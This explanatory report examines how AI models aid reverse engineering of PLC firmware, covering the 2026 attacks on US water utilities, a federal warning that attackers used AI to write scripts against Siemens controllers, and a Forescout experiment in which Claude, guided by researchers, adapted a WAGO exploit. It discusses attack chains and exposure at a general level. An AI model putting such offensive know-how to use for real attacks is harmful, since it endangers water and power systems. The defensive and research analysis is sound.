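# AI reverse engineering of firmware and the security of old industrial controllers

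## Old industrial controllers and how their firmware is read

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. PLCs run waterworks, power stations, food plants and assembly lines. They are a type of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes rather than office systems. Every PLC contains firmware, the built-in software that makes its hardware work. Manufacturers seldom publish the source code, so attackers, security researchers and people who repair machines have to study the product itself to learn how it works. This used to take rare skills and months of work. AI models now do part of it, and how much difference that makes depends a good deal on which part they do.

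### What a PLC does in a pump station

In a small station that pumps water from a well up to a tank on a hill, a sensor measures the water level in the tank. The PLC reads the sensor, runs its program, switches the pump on or off, and starts again. In *SoK*, a review of 133 papers on PLC security, López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024) call this loop the scan cycle. It takes milliseconds and should take the same time on every pass; if a pass takes too long, a timer puts the controller into a fault state. The first PLC, the Modicon 084 of 1968, replaced panels of relays (switches worked by an electric current) that had to be rewired whenever their function changed. A PLC's function can be changed by loading a new program.

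That program is separate from the firmware. An engineer writes the control program for the waterworks on an ordinary computer, loads it into the PLC, and can quickly change it. It might start the pump when the tank falls below two metres, stop it at four, and sound an alarm if the pump is running but the level is not rising. The firmware comes from the manufacturer. It starts the processor, reads the electrical inputs, handles network messages and runs whatever control program the engineer has loaded. The engineer normally never sees the firmware's code and can only replace all of it with another version from the manufacturer. A mistake in the control program therefore affects one pump station, while a mistake in the firmware affects every controller of that model running that version, including those in dairies and power stations.

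### Why controllers stay in service for decades

Office computers last three to five years. For OT the usual figure is 10 to 15, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the American standards institute's manual on the subject, and some systems pass 20. Randy Fischer of Rockwell Automation, one of the large PLC makers, writes that it is not uncommon to find a plant running systems that went in more than 35 years ago. (Rockwell would like to sell those plants something newer, but the claim fits the rest of the evidence.)

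Old controllers stay in use mostly because the machines and buildings they control were expensive and still work. Replacing a controller also means buying hardware, rewriting and retesting the control program, and stopping the process in the meantime. A legacy controller is one still in service whose design predates modern security or whose maker no longer supports it. Old plants can also contain new software. *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems* (McNamara, 2026) describes modern software now running inside systems that date from 30 years ago.

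The long life of these controllers matters more because most owners don't keep the firmware up to date. The usual fix for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a device do what its owner doesn't allow, is a new firmware version. An office computer installs the update automatically overnight, but NIST explains that in a plant, the manufacturer and the owner must both test it first, the owner must schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may then need revalidation. Often only one company can service the equipment, and an owner who installs another firm's software without that company's approval can lose support.

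Several groups have measured patching delays on devices that can be reached directly from the public internet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, examined more than 100,000 such devices and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked individual devices for up to four years and saw a firmware update on only 0.5% of Siemens controllers and 1.8% of those from Allen-Bradley, a Rockwell brand. The figure for Tridium's building-automation controllers was much higher, at 22 to 30%. The two studies' results are hard to reconcile, though a different mix of equipment may explain part of the gap.

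A newer count suggests that little has improved. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found 68,243 exposed OT devices, though some were probably researchers' decoys. About 1,200 controllers of a single Rockwell model still had a serious flaw that became public in January 2018, more than seven years earlier. All these figures exclude equipment behind company firewalls. Dodson and colleagues suspect that this equipment waits about as long for updates, because they have to go through the same contractors and testing.

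### Why many old designs accept any command

Many old PLCs carry out a correctly formed command without checking who sent it. This made more sense when engineers designed the older industrial protocols (the message formats that controllers and computers use to communicate), because the messages travelled over dedicated cable inside a plant and anybody who could send one was already in the building. Processors were small, and NIST notes that older systems may still lack the computing resources for encryption and often have no password protection. A login screen could also delay an operator in an emergency. Manufacturers later put the same messages onto ordinary networks, so people outside the building could send them too.

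Newer equipment is better protected. Siemens added encryption and authentication (a check on who is sending) to its controller protocol in 2014, but Rodda and Mavroudis point out that the update was not compatible with the older S7-300, which remains open to forged messages.

The security firm Digital Bond coined the phrase "insecure by design" for this condition during Project Basecamp, its study of industrial devices. Its head, Dale Peterson, wrote in 2013 that most vulnerabilities in industrial control systems matter little because most of the protocols and controllers are insecure anyway (quoted in SecurityWeek). About a decade after Basecamp, Forescout, another security company, published a follow-up cataloguing 56 vulnerabilities that CISA (2022), the American cybersecurity agency, attributed to insecure-by-design practices. Nine concern protocols with no authentication, according to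 Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments*, and many others concern authentication that does not work. Forescout expected many of the 56 to stay unpatched for a long time because they lie in functions the equipment needs.

Peterson's point applies to AI analysis of firmware. If a controller carries out any command, an attacker who wants to stop a pump gains nothing from analyzing its code, however well. Such a controller depends for its protection on segmentation, which means dividing a network so that only the few places that need a device can reach it. Without segmentation, an attacker has little work to do. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers disrupted American water and energy utilities through exposed controllers.

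Knowledge of the firmware helps an attacker in two other cases. Newer controllers check the sender, so an attacker needs a way past the check. On an old controller, a firmware flaw can give greater access than the protocol alone, as Dodson and colleagues note.

### Reading firmware without the source code

Programmers write source code in languages that people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a program in the form a machine runs. Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by studying the product itself, without its design documents or source code. For firmware, it means working back from the binary toward readable source code, as far as possible.

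An analyst first needs a copy of the firmware. Many manufacturers offer firmware updates for download. Others encrypt them or supply them only to customers, so the analyst may have to buy a device and extract the firmware from it.

The next step is to translate the machine code into a form people can read. A disassembler lists the processor's instructions, and a decompiler rebuilds something that looks like source code. Neither can recover what the compiler discarded, above all the names. If the original line amounted to "if tank_level is above high_limit, run stop_pump", the decompiler will produce something like "if value_12 is above 400, run function_88", which is correct but doesn't show that the code stops a pump when the level in a tank gets too high.

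Understanding the code takes the longest. The analyst has to work out what function_88 does, what value_12 measures and which other parts of the program use them, then do the same for thousands more. Manuals help, as do leftover error messages and any well-known shared software in the firmware. PLCs are harder to understand than most devices. López-Morales and colleagues describe their architectures as opaque, varied and unlike those of ordinary computers, with several pieces of firmware in one controller.

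The analyst then tests this interpretation of the code on a real controller on a bench or on a simulated one, because decompilers make mistakes and timing or wiring can change what the code does in practice. A simulation is cheaper than a bench, but someone has to imitate the missing hardware well enough for the firmware to run.

AI agents, meaning models that run tools and act on the results in a loop, help most with the long middle stage of this work, analyzing the code. Because decompiled code is text, a language model can read a function, suggest that it probably stops a pump, name it sensibly, and go on to the next few thousand at little cost. Agents can also compare two versions of the same firmware and write the small programs that an analyst uses for testing. They are less useful for opening a case and copying the firmware off a chip, and an agent can't confirm its reading of the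 code without a controller or a good simulation.

Evidence from real attacks is narrower. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers are using AI to write scripts that target Siemens controllers, and the agencies judge that this "dramatically" cuts the expertise and time required. The scripts draw on published information about known flaws, so the AI is helping people use what others have already found, which is easier than reading unfamiliar firmware.

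### The chain of costs

An attacker who takes the firmware route needs a copy of the firmware, an understanding of it, and a flaw in it. The attacker must then develop an exploit, a program or input that makes use of the flaw, and it has to work every time. The attacker must also reach the device and cause a physical effect, and the difficulty of that last step is easy to underestimate. Switching off a pump is simple, but the tank may still hold a day's water, and an operator may notice and switch to manual control.

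An invented example shows how these links interact. Two towns, Northby and Southby, own pump stations with the same PLC, which does check who is sending commands. Northby's PLC is exposed, while Southby's sits on a segmented network, so an attacker would have to break into the waterworks' offices and then find a way across. Understanding the firmware takes 150 days of skilled work. Getting a copy of the firmware, finding a flaw, making the exploit reliable and planning the physical effect take another 39 days in total. Reaching the controller takes 1 day in Northby and 400 in Southby, so the whole attack takes 190 days in Northby and 589 in Southby.

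If an AI tool cuts the 150 days to 5, an attack on Northby takes 45 days and one on Southby takes 444. An attacker with two months could attack neither town before but can now attack Northby. Southby is in practice as safe as it was. If Northby had owned an older PLC that accepts any command, the tool would have changed little there either, because the attacker could have skipped analyzing the firmware.

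This calculation is a little too simple. Someone who can't read binaries would never finish the 150 days of work, so the tool's uplift (the extra ability a person gains from it) is far larger for them than for an expert. The attacker also does most of the firmware work only once per controller model, but has to repeat the work of gaining access and causing a physical effect at every site.

Dodson and colleagues have the best evidence on which step held attackers back, though it predates the recent attacks. They found tens of thousands of controllers exposed on the internet, and most of those they tracked stayed at the same address for years. Although the controllers were easy to reach, hardly any attackers targeted them. Over one year, 120 decoy controllers in 22 countries recorded about 80,000 interactions. Around 1,000 tried to change how the equipment behaved, and all but nine of those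 came from variants of Mirai, malware written to take over webcams and routers. Dodson and colleagues attributed the lack of attacks to the high barrier to entry, the variety of controllers and the limited computing resources on each one. They also warned that a powerful tool in the hands of unskilled attackers "can change the threat model in a very short period".

The finding that the risk was low is now out of date, but the reasoning behind it has held up better. AI makes each unfamiliar controller easier to learn, so attackers can get started more easily and the variety of controllers offers less protection. But AI doesn't add memory to an old PLC or make stopping a pump profitable.

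Stuxnet and Triton show how much work the whole chain took when people did all of it by hand. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran through their Siemens controllers. Those controllers were not on the internet, so its makers reached them through Windows computers, and they had to understand the centrifuges as well as the code. Triton, which investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the safety controllers that shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. Its makers had worked out a proprietary protocol and tampered with the controllers' firmware, but they still shut the plant down by mistake, which exposed the attack. Dodson and colleagues class both as state-sponsored.

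Repairers and defenders read the same firmware, but the expensive links fall in other places.

| Link | Attacker | Repairer | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the firmware | Downloads it or buys a device | Has the machine in the workshop | Owns the device, and can ask the maker |
| Understanding it | Long | Long | Long |
| Finding something | One usable flaw | The check that blocks the repair | Ideally every serious flaw |
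| Making it work | A reliable exploit | A change that leaves the machine safe | A fix that does not disturb the process |
| Reaching the device | Easy if exposed, hard if segmented | Already there | Every affected controller, one outage at a time |
| Physical effect | Disruption or damage | The machine runs again | The process carries on as before |

Repairers are usually looking for a manufacturer lock, a software restriction that stops owners or independent workshops from servicing or changing equipment. For instance, the lock might prevent a machine from starting after an independent mechanic has fitted a working part. Repairers can easily access the device and know what physical effect they want, so most of their work is understanding the firmware. Making firmware easier to understand therefore helps them a great deal, though contracts or copyright law can still restrict what they do.

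A defender gains less than an attacker from the same AI tool. Even if the waterworks in Northby used the tool and found the flaw in a week, the waterworks would still need a fix from a manufacturer that may have stopped supporting the controller years ago. It would then have to test the fix, wait for an outage and install it on every affected controller, while an attacker needs only one that was left unpatched. For systems that can no longer be patched, NIST recommends compensating controls, such as a firewall that inspects each message and blocks dangerous ones. This makes the controller harder to reach without anyone having to read or change its firmware.

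## The 2026 attacks on exposed controllers in the United States

Many American utilities had controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, like the one at the pump station in the invented town of Northby. By March 2026 attackers were disrupting controllers at water, energy and local-government sites, and on 26 and 27 July attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone. In August federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers. The official case against Iran covers only the spring attacks, and the published evidence of AI use concerns only the Siemens scripts, so the evidence does not establish a single AI-driven campaign by Iran.

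### The spring campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is the official account of the attacks that followed. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, Treasury and CNMF (a cyber force within the US military) issued this advisory on 7 April and updated it on 22 July. The attackers used the manufacturers' own engineering software to connect to exposed, misconfigured controllers from Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens. They copied the control programs, then changed or deleted parts of them.

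At one site the FBI found a replacement program that still ran the equipment but overrode the instructions keeping it within safe limits. The agencies also found false data on operators' screens and changes that disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

All of this happened in the control program. To make a harmful change there, an attacker needs some idea of what the plant does, but doesn't need to know how the firmware works, because the manufacturer's software already handles communication with it.

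The agencies "assess" that a group affiliated with Iran was responsible, meaning that they judged this from incomplete evidence. They point to a similar campaign that began in November 2023, when a group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices made by the Israeli firm Unitronics. They link that group to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps but do not say outright that the same people carried out the 2026 attacks.

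### Minnesota, 26 and 27 July

On Monday 27 July, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, report that attackers had shut down the controls for the well and the plant, temporarily leaving the town with only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible for a few hours.

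Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that workers took manual control of the pump and had water flowing again within a couple of hours. Braham's mayor, Nate George, said in a statement that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026). Staff may well have both run the pump manually and restored the backup.

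Three other cities had disclosed attacks by Tuesday, as FOX 9's *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack* records:

- Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost contact with controllers that track water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms over a cellular network. The failures affected two water towers and several wastewater lift stations (which pump sewage uphill), according to Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*. Crews kept the system running, and the city restored communications by Tuesday afternoon.
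- Maple Plain lost some automated controls. Its public works staff kept water and wastewater running without interruption, according to the City of Maple Plain (2026), though McLaughlin adds that officials briefly declared a state of emergency.
- South St. Paul told residents that the water was safe and that they could use it as normal, according to FOX 9's *Several MN water facilities targeted by cyber attacks*.

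The figure of more than 30 comes from Minnesota IT Services, the state's technology agency, which counted a system once investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone's water supply changed. Of the four named cities, only Braham reported a plant going offline.

### What operators lost, and what they could still do by hand

FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice of 30 July, describes the damage. The attackers reached Rockwell controllers over the internet, changed their network addresses and set passwords on them. A controller with a new address disappears from the control room's screens because the utility's computers keep trying to reach it at the old one. The password then locks the utility's staff out of the controller.

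Some utilities lost only the ability to monitor their equipment, while at others the equipment itself malfunctioned. The FBI and EPA explain that the outcome depended partly on whether the controller ran a pump or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several of its sites, so the July attackers sometimes did more than lock people out.

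Manual operation means someone drives to the pump, bypasses the controller, and starts or stops the motor by hand while watching the gauges. In *Iranian hackers and America's Achilles heel on water*, Akoto (2026) describes utilities shutting down their control computers and sending staff out to do this. Manual operation was probably the affected towns' most important protection, and it works equally well against crude and clever attacks, provided somebody has noticed the attack.

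Manual operation also takes people. A water operator in Cavendish, Vermont, told McLaughlin that he is one of two operators for the town's water and wastewater. Two people can run one pump by hand for a morning, but running every pump that way for a month would be much harder. CISA (2026) reported on 30 July that the attacks had forced some utilities into "sustained manual operations", but did not say where or for how long.

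The spring campaign shows a weakness in relying on this fallback. In Braham, staff knew at once that something was wrong because the pump stopped. If an attacker disables the alarms and leaves the screens looking normal, staff have no reason to drive out to the pump. "Operators see normal displays," Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026).

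### The spread beyond Minnesota, and who had to boil water

By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. CyberScoop reported nine affected systems in Michigan and one wastewater lift station in South Dakota. Attackers also got into a drinking water system in Oregon, according to OPB's *Oregon drinking water system accessed in recent cyber attacks* (2026). A week after the federal notice, WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, warned its members in *Ongoing Threat Activity Targeting PLCs* (2026) that the activity was "still ongoing and expanding".

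Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) traces the later figure of 12 states to reports by ABC News on 4 August and CBS News two days later. CISA gave its own national figure only in late August, when it reported activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the sector during July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) refers to utilities instead of systems, but one utility can own several systems. "Targeting" also doesn't necessarily mean that the attackers got in every time.

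Reports conflict on whether anyone had to boil their water. CISA wrote that the attacks had led to boil-water notices but did not say where. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* reported that there were none in Minnesota. Braham asked people to use less water. Utilities tell people to boil water when pressure drops, because untreated groundwater can then seep into the pipes, but Braham still had its water tower to maintain pressure.

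The boil-water notice whose location is known was in Clayton County, Georgia, outside Atlanta. A pump station failed there at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, leaving some customers with low pressure or no water. Crews restored pressure by about 4 a.m., and the water authority lifted its precautionary notice the next day after tests showed that the water was safe. Williams (2026), in *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*, reports that the authority announced a week later that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure. This gives the Georgia notice a possible link to the attacks. Minnesota had no boil-water notices, but CISA refers to notices in the plural, which suggests that there were others.

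Iranian hackers reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days, though nobody lost power. The news emerged in late August, and *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026) relays it from the Telegraph. Little has emerged since September about new attacks in this series. That is weak evidence that they stopped, because CISA did not give a figure for the July attacks until late August.

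### The controllers and how they came to be online

The federal notice names Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and Rockwell Automation (2026) adds the Micro820 and Micro850. Security specialists quoted in the press describe the water sector's equipment as decades old, which is a fair generalisation, but the FBI and EPA do not give the age of the controllers that were attacked. The agencies advise owners to plan replacements for equipment its maker no longer supports, without saying whether this includes the MicroLogix models. Rockwell has published instructions for regaining access to both MicroLogix models.

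The controllers' age and support status probably mattered less in this attack than one would expect. Rockwell Automation reports that the attackers turned on passwords where nobody had set one, so the controllers had a password function that their owners hadn't used. A newer, fully supported controller installed the same way would have been open to the same attack, and firmware updates don't set passwords for owners.

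Third parties had often done the installation. CISA warned that even well-run utilities may have cellular modems that a vendor or contractor installed and nobody documented. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from third parties, which could let an attacker repeat one success at many customers. A contractor who connects twenty towns in the same way in effect gives them all the same flaw, which will never have a CVE, the public catalogue number for a known vulnerability.

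Small utilities also face few demands to look for such problems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), the country has nearly 49,500 community water systems, and 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. Federal law requires larger systems to assess their risks, including those to their computers, but assessment is voluntary for systems of Braham's size. Even systems covered by the law do not always comply. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated the basic requirements. In March 2023 the EPA had tried to make states check the security of operational technology during their regular inspections, but it withdrew the rule that October after opponents challenged it in court.

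Some operators have avoided the problem by staying offline. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he loves technology but has kept remote connections out of his own system because securing them would take too much time, money and expertise.

### Who was responsible

As of 12 August, the US government had not officially blamed anyone for the July attacks, McLaughlin reported. Minnesota's technology agency saw similarities in the timing and equipment, but investigators had not determined whether a single culprit was behind every incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, according to several US officials, intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely attacker but had not reached a definitive conclusion.

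President Trump and Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, each assigned blame without offering evidence. Trump dismissed the idea of Iranian involvement and blamed the state's "grossly incompetent" officials, while Walz blamed Iran and said that Trump knew it was responsible, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Joe Slowik of the intelligence company Dataminr attributes the attacks to the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Stengle and Tucker that it was right to "treat it like it's Iran until proven otherwise". That is sensible advice for defending a waterworks, but it doesn't identify the attacker. Forescout told CyberScoop that it had not attributed the activity to anyone.

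The CyberAv3ngers channel on Telegram claimed responsibility for "attacks on U.S. infrastructure", according to a report of 31 July. WaterISAC shared the report with a reminder that such groups commonly claim responsibility, truthfully or not, to spread fear. On 24 August the US Treasury sanctioned several Iranian hackers, but Greig reports that they worked for the Ministry of Intelligence, a separate body from the Revolutionary Guards, and the offences he lists do not include the July attacks.

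Iran remains the most likely attacker. It had a motive, and the agencies had already connected it to attacks on similar equipment that spring. The similarity in method is weaker evidence than it seems, because setting a password on an unprotected controller takes so little skill that many other groups could have done it.

### The Siemens advisory of 19 August

Three weeks after the attacks in Minnesota, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published their warning about Siemens S7 controllers. They did not name a country or group as responsible. The warning lists five product lines as targets, from the old S7-200 and S7-300 to the current S7-1500, including versions that perform safety functions.

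The agencies state as fact that attackers are looking for exposed Siemens controllers in the United States that run outdated software or have weak protection, and that they use AI to write and quickly revise scripts that can read and change data in a controller. The attackers draw on public information and freely available software for communicating with Siemens equipment, and they disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

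The agencies "assess" that the activity is "likely" reconnaissance, meant to develop the attackers' abilities and prepare for later disruption, but in their summary they report reconnaissance and capability development without that hedge. They are also unclear about whether the attackers have already written data. In one place they list both reading and writing data among the attackers' actions, and in another they describe writing as something the attackers are preparing to do. The harms they describe, such as damaged equipment and safety incidents, are all potential. They report no damaged plant and do not say how many controllers were compromised.

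The claim that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed is also a judgement. The agencies publish no comparison with the same work done without AI, and they do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. The claim is still plausible, because writing a short program around well-documented software is routine for current models.

The agencies refer owners to Siemens for patches, advice on particular models and help checking that an update suits their plant. The advisory includes no statement from Siemens about the attacks. How much the company can do also depends on the model. The S7-300, one of the listed targets, cannot use the stronger protocol that Siemens introduced in 2014.

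Jones (2026) called the attacks an "AI-fueled campaign" in *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn*. That description is fair for the scripts, but the attackers still depended on finding a poorly protected controller.

### No firmware analysis, and no sign of AI in Minnesota

| | Spring campaign | July attacks | Siemens activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Rockwell, Schneider Electric, Siemens | Rockwell | Siemens |
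| What the attackers did | Altered control programs and displays | Locked operators out; altered some control programs | Wrote and refined scripts, looked for targets |
| Reported effects | Disruption and financial loss | Lost view and control, low pressure, flooding | None published |
| Official attribution | Iranian-affiliated group | None as of 12 August | None |
| Reported use of AI | None | None | Writing scripts |
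| Reported reverse engineering of firmware | None | None | None |

The bottom row matters most for judging what AI has changed. In July the attackers used ordinary functions of controllers that they could already reach. Forescout concluded that they could have caused the reported effects without exploiting any vulnerability, according to The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026). The Siemens scripts exploit vulnerabilities, but only known ones. An attack on Northby using either approach would not require the 150 days of studying firmware.

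No official account mentions AI in the Minnesota attacks. Forescout described mass scanning to CyberScoop, with no sign of custom malware or previously unknown flaws, and a WaterISAC analyst spoke of "low sophisticated tactics" in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The suggestion of AI comes from general commentary, such as remarks by security executives in Food Manufacturing that AI makes attacks on such equipment faster and easier. That may be true, but it is not evidence that these attackers used it. They could have asked a chatbot for help, and a changed password would not show this, but the attacks were easy enough to carry out without one.

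As far as anyone has shown, the most disruptive of these attacks on American water systems did not depend on better AI models, so restricting models would not have stopped it. But if attackers can do this much with so little skill, there is plenty of equipment they could attack with a tool that gave them more.

### Counting the exposed controllers

It is hard to say exactly how much equipment is exposed. Rodda and Mavroudis counted 68,243 exposed devices, but their count includes operational technology of all kinds. Several newer counts cover PLCs or Rockwell equipment specifically.

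| Who counted | When published or measured | What they counted | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | April 2026 | Rockwell devices | 5,219 | 3,891 |
| Forescout | 3 August 2026 | Rockwell controllers | 4,407 | 2,844 |
| Georgia Tech | Reported August 2026 | PLCs in several sectors | More than 7,000 | Not given |

The Censys figures come from VPN Central's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs*, and Georgia Tech's come from Williams. Forescout (2026) queried an existing index of internet-connected devices. This method is quick, but an index includes only devices that responded to the most recent scan, and some may be researchers' decoys. It also doesn't show who owns a device or what it does, so a listed controller might run a town's only well or sit on a student's desk.

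Between April and August the American figure fell by 1,047, while the figure for the rest of the world rose by 235. Some American owners may have disconnected their controllers in response to the April advisory. But different companies made the April and August counts, and a difference in what each recognises as a Rockwell device could produce the same pattern. The July attacks may also have lowered the August count, since a controller that an attacker has knocked off the network no longer responds.

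The counts also do not measure how many controllers attackers have compromised. Forescout found 22 exposed Rockwell controllers in cities that had suffered attacks, 19 of them on the same mobile carrier's network, but could not confirm that attackers had accessed any of them, The Hacker News reports. The shared carrier fits what CISA found about cellular modems, so mobile networks may be a good place to look for other exposed controllers.

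Saman Zonouz and his colleagues at Georgia Tech found controllers at sites including water plants, hospitals and airports, and told the owners that anyone on the internet could reach the devices. About 30% of the controllers then came offline. Zonouz told Williams that most of the controllers were online for convenience, so that operators could look after them without driving to the plant.

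## Adapting an exploit to another controller: the WAGO experiment

Nobody has shown that the attackers who hit American utilities in 2026 studied any firmware, so the evidence on how well AI does that work comes from laboratories. Forescout published one experiment about a month after the Minnesota attacks. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one controller made by the German company WAGO, and they asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt it to a related controller. Claude succeeded with a lot of help. The final stage cost $535.74 in model use and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. Kovacs (2026) covered the result on 1 September in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* and noted that a controller had stopped working by the end of the process.

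### What the researchers started with

The flaw is in Nucleus, a TCP/IP stack (the software a device uses to communicate over a network) that WAGO built into many of its products. Anyone who can reach a vulnerable controller can use the flaw to run their own code on it without a password. Forescout's researchers had discovered the flaw and written an exploit for the WAGO 750-852. They later reused that exploit for Forescout's *Deep lateral movement in OT networks*, a laboratory demonstration in which an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge.

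For the new experiment, the researchers gave Claude the old exploit, the firmware of a second model, the 750-831, and a real 750-831 to test on. They had no source code and no debugger, a tool that shows step by step what a processor is doing. WAGO had already listed the 750-831 as vulnerable. The researchers skipped several steps in developing an attack because they already had the firmware, a known flaw and access to the device. They still had to understand the new firmware and make the exploit work on it.

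### How much help Claude needed

The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they asked it to find the flaw, it pointed to a different one, possibly a previously unknown vulnerability, which they set aside for later. In another session, it misread the relevant part of the firmware and wrote an exploit that did not work, though its notes were useful in the next session. It then confirmed the original flaw and crashed the controller, with the researchers steering it away from dead ends.

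Running code on the controller was much harder, and the first attempts failed. Claude tested wrong explanations and studied unrelated parts of the firmware, and several sessions reached the limit on how much text it could hold at once. The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, in a version that could hold five times as much text. They also showed it where the flaw was in the firmware and worked through parts of the code with it.

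That combination succeeded, but the researchers had changed the model, its working space and their own contribution at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much the stronger model mattered. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously" and needed help with what to exploit and how.

### Why the second controller took most of the effort

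An exploit of this kind diverts a running program from its normal path to the attacker's code. It needs the exact positions of things inside the firmware, and these differ from one model to the next, just as directions to a room in one office building can lead to the wrong room in another, even if the same architect designed both.

New positions alone were not enough, because the 750-831 also behaved differently from the 750-852 while the exploit was running. Failed attempts looked much alike from the outside because each one crashed the controller. A debugger would probably have shown where each attempt went wrong. Without one, Claude and the researcher had to work out the cause from the firmware and the crashes, which took most of the eight and a half hours.

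Once they understood the cause, Claude took 12 minutes to get from a harmless test to two small programs that ran on the controller and sent messages over the network. Writing a short program for a machine one already controls is fairly ordinary programming, which models do well. A controller's unfamiliar design therefore protects it mainly by making it harder to gain control. An attacker who has done that can try out new programs with little effort.

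### What the $535.74 covers

The published cost and time cover only the last stage. They leave out the earlier sessions with Sonnet, the researchers' pay, the work on the original exploit and the price of the controller. Cybersecurity Dive reported eight hours as the total, which understates how long the job took.

The model's output seems to account for only a small part of the bill. Forescout reports that the model wrote 1.3 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. In its earlier tests of AI models, Forescout put the price of Opus 4.6 at up to $25 per million tokens of output, so the output would cost at most about $33. The other $500 or so presumably went on rereading the growing record of the session, because AI companies also charge for what a model reads at each step. If so, most of the money paid for a long search with many wrong turns, and a model that took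 fewer could do the same job for far less.

### Who gained from the AI

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the controller. "That is true right now," the company writes. This is an opinion, since nobody timed a researcher doing so, but it comes from people who had already written an exploit for the sister model.

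For an expert, the uplift may have been zero or negative. Beginners usually have more to gain from such a tool, but Claude got stuck until somebody who could read disassembled firmware told it where to look. A beginner with the same budget would probably have found, at best, a way to crash the controller. A crash can disrupt a pump, but the attackers in July did at least as much damage without any exploit.

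One success on one target also isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The 750-831 might have been an unusually difficult controller, or Claude might have failed on the next one, and $535.74 could be well above or below the typical cost.

Forescout sells products that monitor and protect this kind of equipment, which gives it a reason to make the danger look large. Its main findings are easier to believe because they go against that interest, describing an AI that was slow, expensive and dependent on experts. Its forecast that the work will become much cheaper does suit its business, so it needs independent evidence.

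### One exploit and many related controllers

Forescout argues in its forecast that an AI could work on many related controllers at once, so the cost of each additional controller matters more than the cost of the first. Human researchers can also divide up this work, but each additional expert costs about as much as the last.

There are certainly enough related controllers. *WAGO* (2021), an advisory from CERT@VDE, a German body that coordinates the reporting of industrial vulnerabilities, lists ten WAGO product lines with this flaw, including both models in the experiment. Most of the ten use an old version of Nucleus. WAGO had no firmware update for these when the advisory came out, so it told owners to isolate them. It promised updates, mostly from January 2022, for eleven other lines that had only some of the other Nucleus flaws. Some Siemens building controllers contain the same flaw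 as the ten WAGO lines.

A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose an expert costs $800 a day and takes five days to adapt the exploit to one product line. Both figures are invented, but the cost of model use comes from Forescout. An attacker who starts with an exploit for one of the ten lines has to adapt it to the other nine.

| Who does the work | Expert's time | Expert's pay | Model use | Total |
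|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 45 days | $36,000 | None | $36,000 |
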